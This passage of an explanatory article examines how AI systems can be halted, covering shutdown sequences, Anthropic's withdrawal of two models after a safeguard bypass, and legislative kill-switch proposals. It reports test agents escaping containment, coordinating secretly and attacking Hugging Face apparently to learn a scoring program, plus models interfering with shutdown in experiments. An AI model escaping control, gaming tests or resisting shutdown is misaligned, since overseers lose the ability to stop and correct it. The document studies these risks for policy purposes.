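None of these halts undoes the orders, payments and e-mails the agent has already sent. Staff have to ask each supplier to cancel the orders, and the supplier may refuse.

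The factory's best first move is probably to revoke the agent's access to the bank account. Perez points out that a model's request does nothing until a program carries it out. That program is ordinary software, and staff can stop it by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in controlled experiments, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation.

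The order of the steps also matters, because cutting the power first could damage the records that show which orders went out. Staff could instead block payments, copy the agent's records, shut down the program and then cancel the orders. None of the AI laws and policies that Perez surveyed sets out such a sequence.

Perez also proposes delaying some actions that nobody can reverse. If the shift manager notices the fault after 50 minutes, the agent will already have ordered about 25 truckloads. If the factory's software held each order for an hour before sending it, the manager could still delete them all. The delay would rarely matter for sand, but it would make a share-trading agent useless.

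A limit on what the agent may do can work even when nobody is watching. With a limit of five truckloads a day, the agent would have stopped ordering after about ten minutes. The Santa Monica Daily Press opinion article *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) makes a similar case for regulating "delegated authority", the power people give an AI system to act without asking for approval at every step.

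### Matching the stop to the incident

A badly chosen shutdown can do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. Taking the model's servers offline would stop the sand orders, but it would also cut off every other customer that uses them.

In *AI Kill Switches*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) advise policymakers on this choice. They point out that a stop can be narrow or broad wherever someone applies it. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down entirely.

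The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or restricting access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator noticing, ending the incident may take several broader stops and more coordination. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions to answer when ordering a stop, which the factory could answer as follows:

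- **Where does the incident come from?** The agent's program, acting on a false reading.
- **What is the least disruptive stop that will end it?** Revoking the agent's access to the bank account.
- **Who controls that stop, and how can someone reach them?** The finance manager, at home on a Friday evening.
- **How will anyone check that it worked?** The bank shows no new payments for ten minutes.

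Companies can easily neglect the question of whether the people needed for a shutdown can be reached. Suppose that halting an escaped agent requires three companies to act, and that each has a 90% chance of responding within half an hour at night (invented figures). If they respond independently, the chance that all three act in time is 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them could halt the agent alone, the chance of halting it in time would be 99.9%. Companies should therefore look for a control that can halt the agent on its own and keep the others as backups.

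Choosing the least disruptive stop also takes information and time. When an incident is spreading quickly and nobody knows its source, it may be better to start with a broad stop and narrow it later.

### How Anthropic withdrew two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which was strong at finding and exploiting software weaknesses and at reasoning about biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

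Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so everyone lost access. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government said it acted because of the bypass of the safeguards. Because the two models were the same underneath, a reliable bypass could have given the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for defenders. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and already known, and said other public models had comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing its own would have done little to stop a determined attacker. Outsiders can't easily judge, because the government has not published even the order.

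Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An executive order from the week before had recognised the risks of advanced AI but did not specify who could halt a model, so the department used export controls.

They were poorly suited to the purpose. The order targeted foreigners, although a bypass works just as well for an American. The order also led Anthropic to cut off the defenders to whom it had made Mythos 5 available.

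The models returned in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, the government validated the fix, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. As with the 737 MAX, the restart depended on a specific repair. But no law required Anthropic and the government to follow this process, and they had to work out the conditions while users waited.

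The halt was simple because Anthropic could cut off access centrally. That would not work for a model whose files anyone can download, since copies run on other people's computers.

### How Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, with reduced safeguards, could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and got out of the test environment onto the internet. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

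Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its test four days later.

OpenAI first described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. In August, OpenAI and researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published reports that replaced that account. The researchers found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

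Hugging Face could act because it had clear evidence of unauthorised activity in systems it controlled. It didn't need to identify the intruder or ask anyone's permission. But it could protect only its own systems, while OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents at their source. If the agents had moved on to a company with weaker defences, Hugging Face would not have known whom to call.

At Hugging Face, the evidence was clear but the source was unknown. In June, the Commerce Department had known which models it wanted to restrict and which company ran them, but the evidence was in dispute.

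Perez notes that the incident also revealed a place to intervene that is missing from his list of six: the channel the agents used to communicate. Closing it might have stopped them from working together, though each agent could have continued alone.

### What was missing when nobody stopped an AI system

The June and July events were unusual because somebody stopped the system. Nobody did in about 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analysed. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

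Perez uses "missing authority" to mean that the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional power to require their use. One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution had a process for suspending it, and courts allowed its use to continue. In an example of missing technology, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016. According to Perez, the means of detecting such a hazard in real time did not yet exist.

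The pattern reverses as systems become more autonomous:

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent acting with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The finding also reverses depending on the kind of harm. Authority was missing in 92% of cases of economic harm but only 20% of cases of physical harm.

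The result for agents is based on only 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. A car that can't detect a pedestrian has little in common with a program that buys too much sand, so the study provides only weak evidence about software agents. Perez also decided to make this comparison after the main study.

#### How far to trust the classification

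Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports. They agreed 91% of the time on whether AI was central to the harm, 80% on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and 60% on whether stopping it had been feasible.

Two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

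κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. It was only 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but feasibility was clearly hard for the models to judge.

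Perez resolved the disagreements with rules written beforehand, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important. He changed five, so two models from different companies can evidently make the same mistake.

The finding that authority is usually missing depends heavily on one rule. The models had to classify cases of deepfakes and similar AI-generated content spread through online platforms as lacking legal authority, because Perez thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove such content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as lacking technology instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to about 41%. Either classification is defensible, because a platform can delete a deepfake once someone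 reports it, but nobody can reliably screen all such content before it appears.

The finding that 80% of incidents involved no stop is more reliable, at least for this collection. The figure was 83% among the 677 incidents on which the models agreed completely. But the collection misses many successful stops and over-represents recent, highly visible harms such as deepfakes, so it can't show how often people stop dangerous AI systems in general.

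### Who would hold the switch

Several American proposals would give someone the missing authority to order a stop or require companies to build the missing controls. They differ mainly in who could give the order and which companies would have to obey it.

| Proposal | Who must be able to stop the system | Who could order it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Large developers and some operators of computing clusters | The developer itself | Under conditions the developer sets in advance |
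| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 | Large developers | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident of a kind the bill defines |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | AI companies | The state | In an emergency |
| Perez's proposal | Every company that controls a place where an agent can be halted | The agency that oversees the system | To avert serious, imminent harm |

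According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, is the first American proposal that would let a public authority halt an AI system that is already running. Developers would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the model and its operating records when they stopped it. But the bill doesn't cover the servers, processors or power supply, and the secretary could act only after an incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, among other recent proposals for AI kill switches.

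California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047 but returned to the idea two years later, in September 2026, when he told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require a kill switch. He acted amid public alarm over the escaped agents and other incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Four outside experts advised the agencies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

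The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations the state released on 18 November. Companies would develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

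Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has focused his proposals on the development of new models. In September 2026, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints that models must pass before companies make them more capable. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would also let the government block risky training. Blocking training can prevent the creation of a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop one that customers are already using.

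Companies' own policies have a similar gap. Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold a model in certain circumstances, but none of their safety frameworks provides for halting one already running. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### Whether governments should have an emergency power

The case for giving a public authority the power to stop a dangerous system is that the companies running it may be unwilling or unable to do so. The developer profits from keeping the system running and usually decides for itself whether the evidence justifies stopping. Even if it wants to stop, it may control only part of the system and be unable to make the other companies shut down theirs.

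The effort to contain Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in 2008, shows the limits of voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website addresses worked together, but a participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Companies that compete with one another, or operate under hostile governments, might cooperate less.

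A government that considers a model dangerous may also act without a dedicated law, as the Commerce Department did in June. Perez therefore proposes a limited emergency power. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire soon unless the agency showed it was still necessary. Affected companies could get a prompt review.

#### Political misuse

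An official could use the power to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help its competitor. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it. The June order gives some support to this concern. So little was published that the public could not have told if the government had acted in bad faith, though the order doesn't show that it did.

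The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department five days to decide. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. But asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a wrongful shutdown could last a week before the department had to answer. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. An expiry date would be a simple improvement, because the government would have to justify continuing a shutdown instead of leaving the company to fight it.

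State and federal powers could also conflict. In his announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. If both governments could order shutdowns, one might order a company to shut down a model that the other wanted to keep available.

#### Disruption to other people

A shutdown can harm users who have nothing to do with the incident. A hospital might rely on the same model as a criminal, and cutting off both could endanger patients. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the secretary to consider requiring a backup or an earlier version of the technology.

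These measures help only if the backup works without the system that has stopped. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as assessing which patients need care first or authorising payments. This would be expensive, since staff need practice working without the AI. But these organisations would need the same backup if the model failed by accident, so the cost is not a strong argument against the emergency power.

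#### Too much control in one place

If one agency could operate every switch directly, a mistake or an intruder there could stop services across the country. But if the power is divided among many agencies, each may wait for another to act. A reasonable compromise is for one agency to order the shutdown while each company keeps its own controls and checks that the order is genuine.

Some researchers propose processors that work only while they have a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Letting the licence run out could stop a system even if its operator refused to cooperate. But whoever renewed the licences would have power over everything running on those processors, and a failure of the renewal system could halt both hospitals and AI laboratories. These risks make such a control much harder to justify than an order to suspend one account.

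#### A plan before the emergency

Whoever holds the legal power, the companies need to know in advance what to do. Perez would require a plan, agreed before an agent goes into use, that binds every company whose help a stop requires. For the factory's sand-buying agent, it could fit on one page:

1. The shift manager may block the agent's payments without asking anyone.
2. The cloud company shuts down the program within 15 minutes of a verified call, after saving its records.
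3. The model's provider refuses further requests from the factory's account if the program starts again elsewhere.
4. The purchasing manager cancels the outstanding orders and approves the restart once someone has repaired the sensor.

The factory could test the plan by sending a false "empty" reading to a copy of the agent that uses a dummy bank account. It could then time how long the orders continue and check whether the cloud company answers the phone on a Friday evening.
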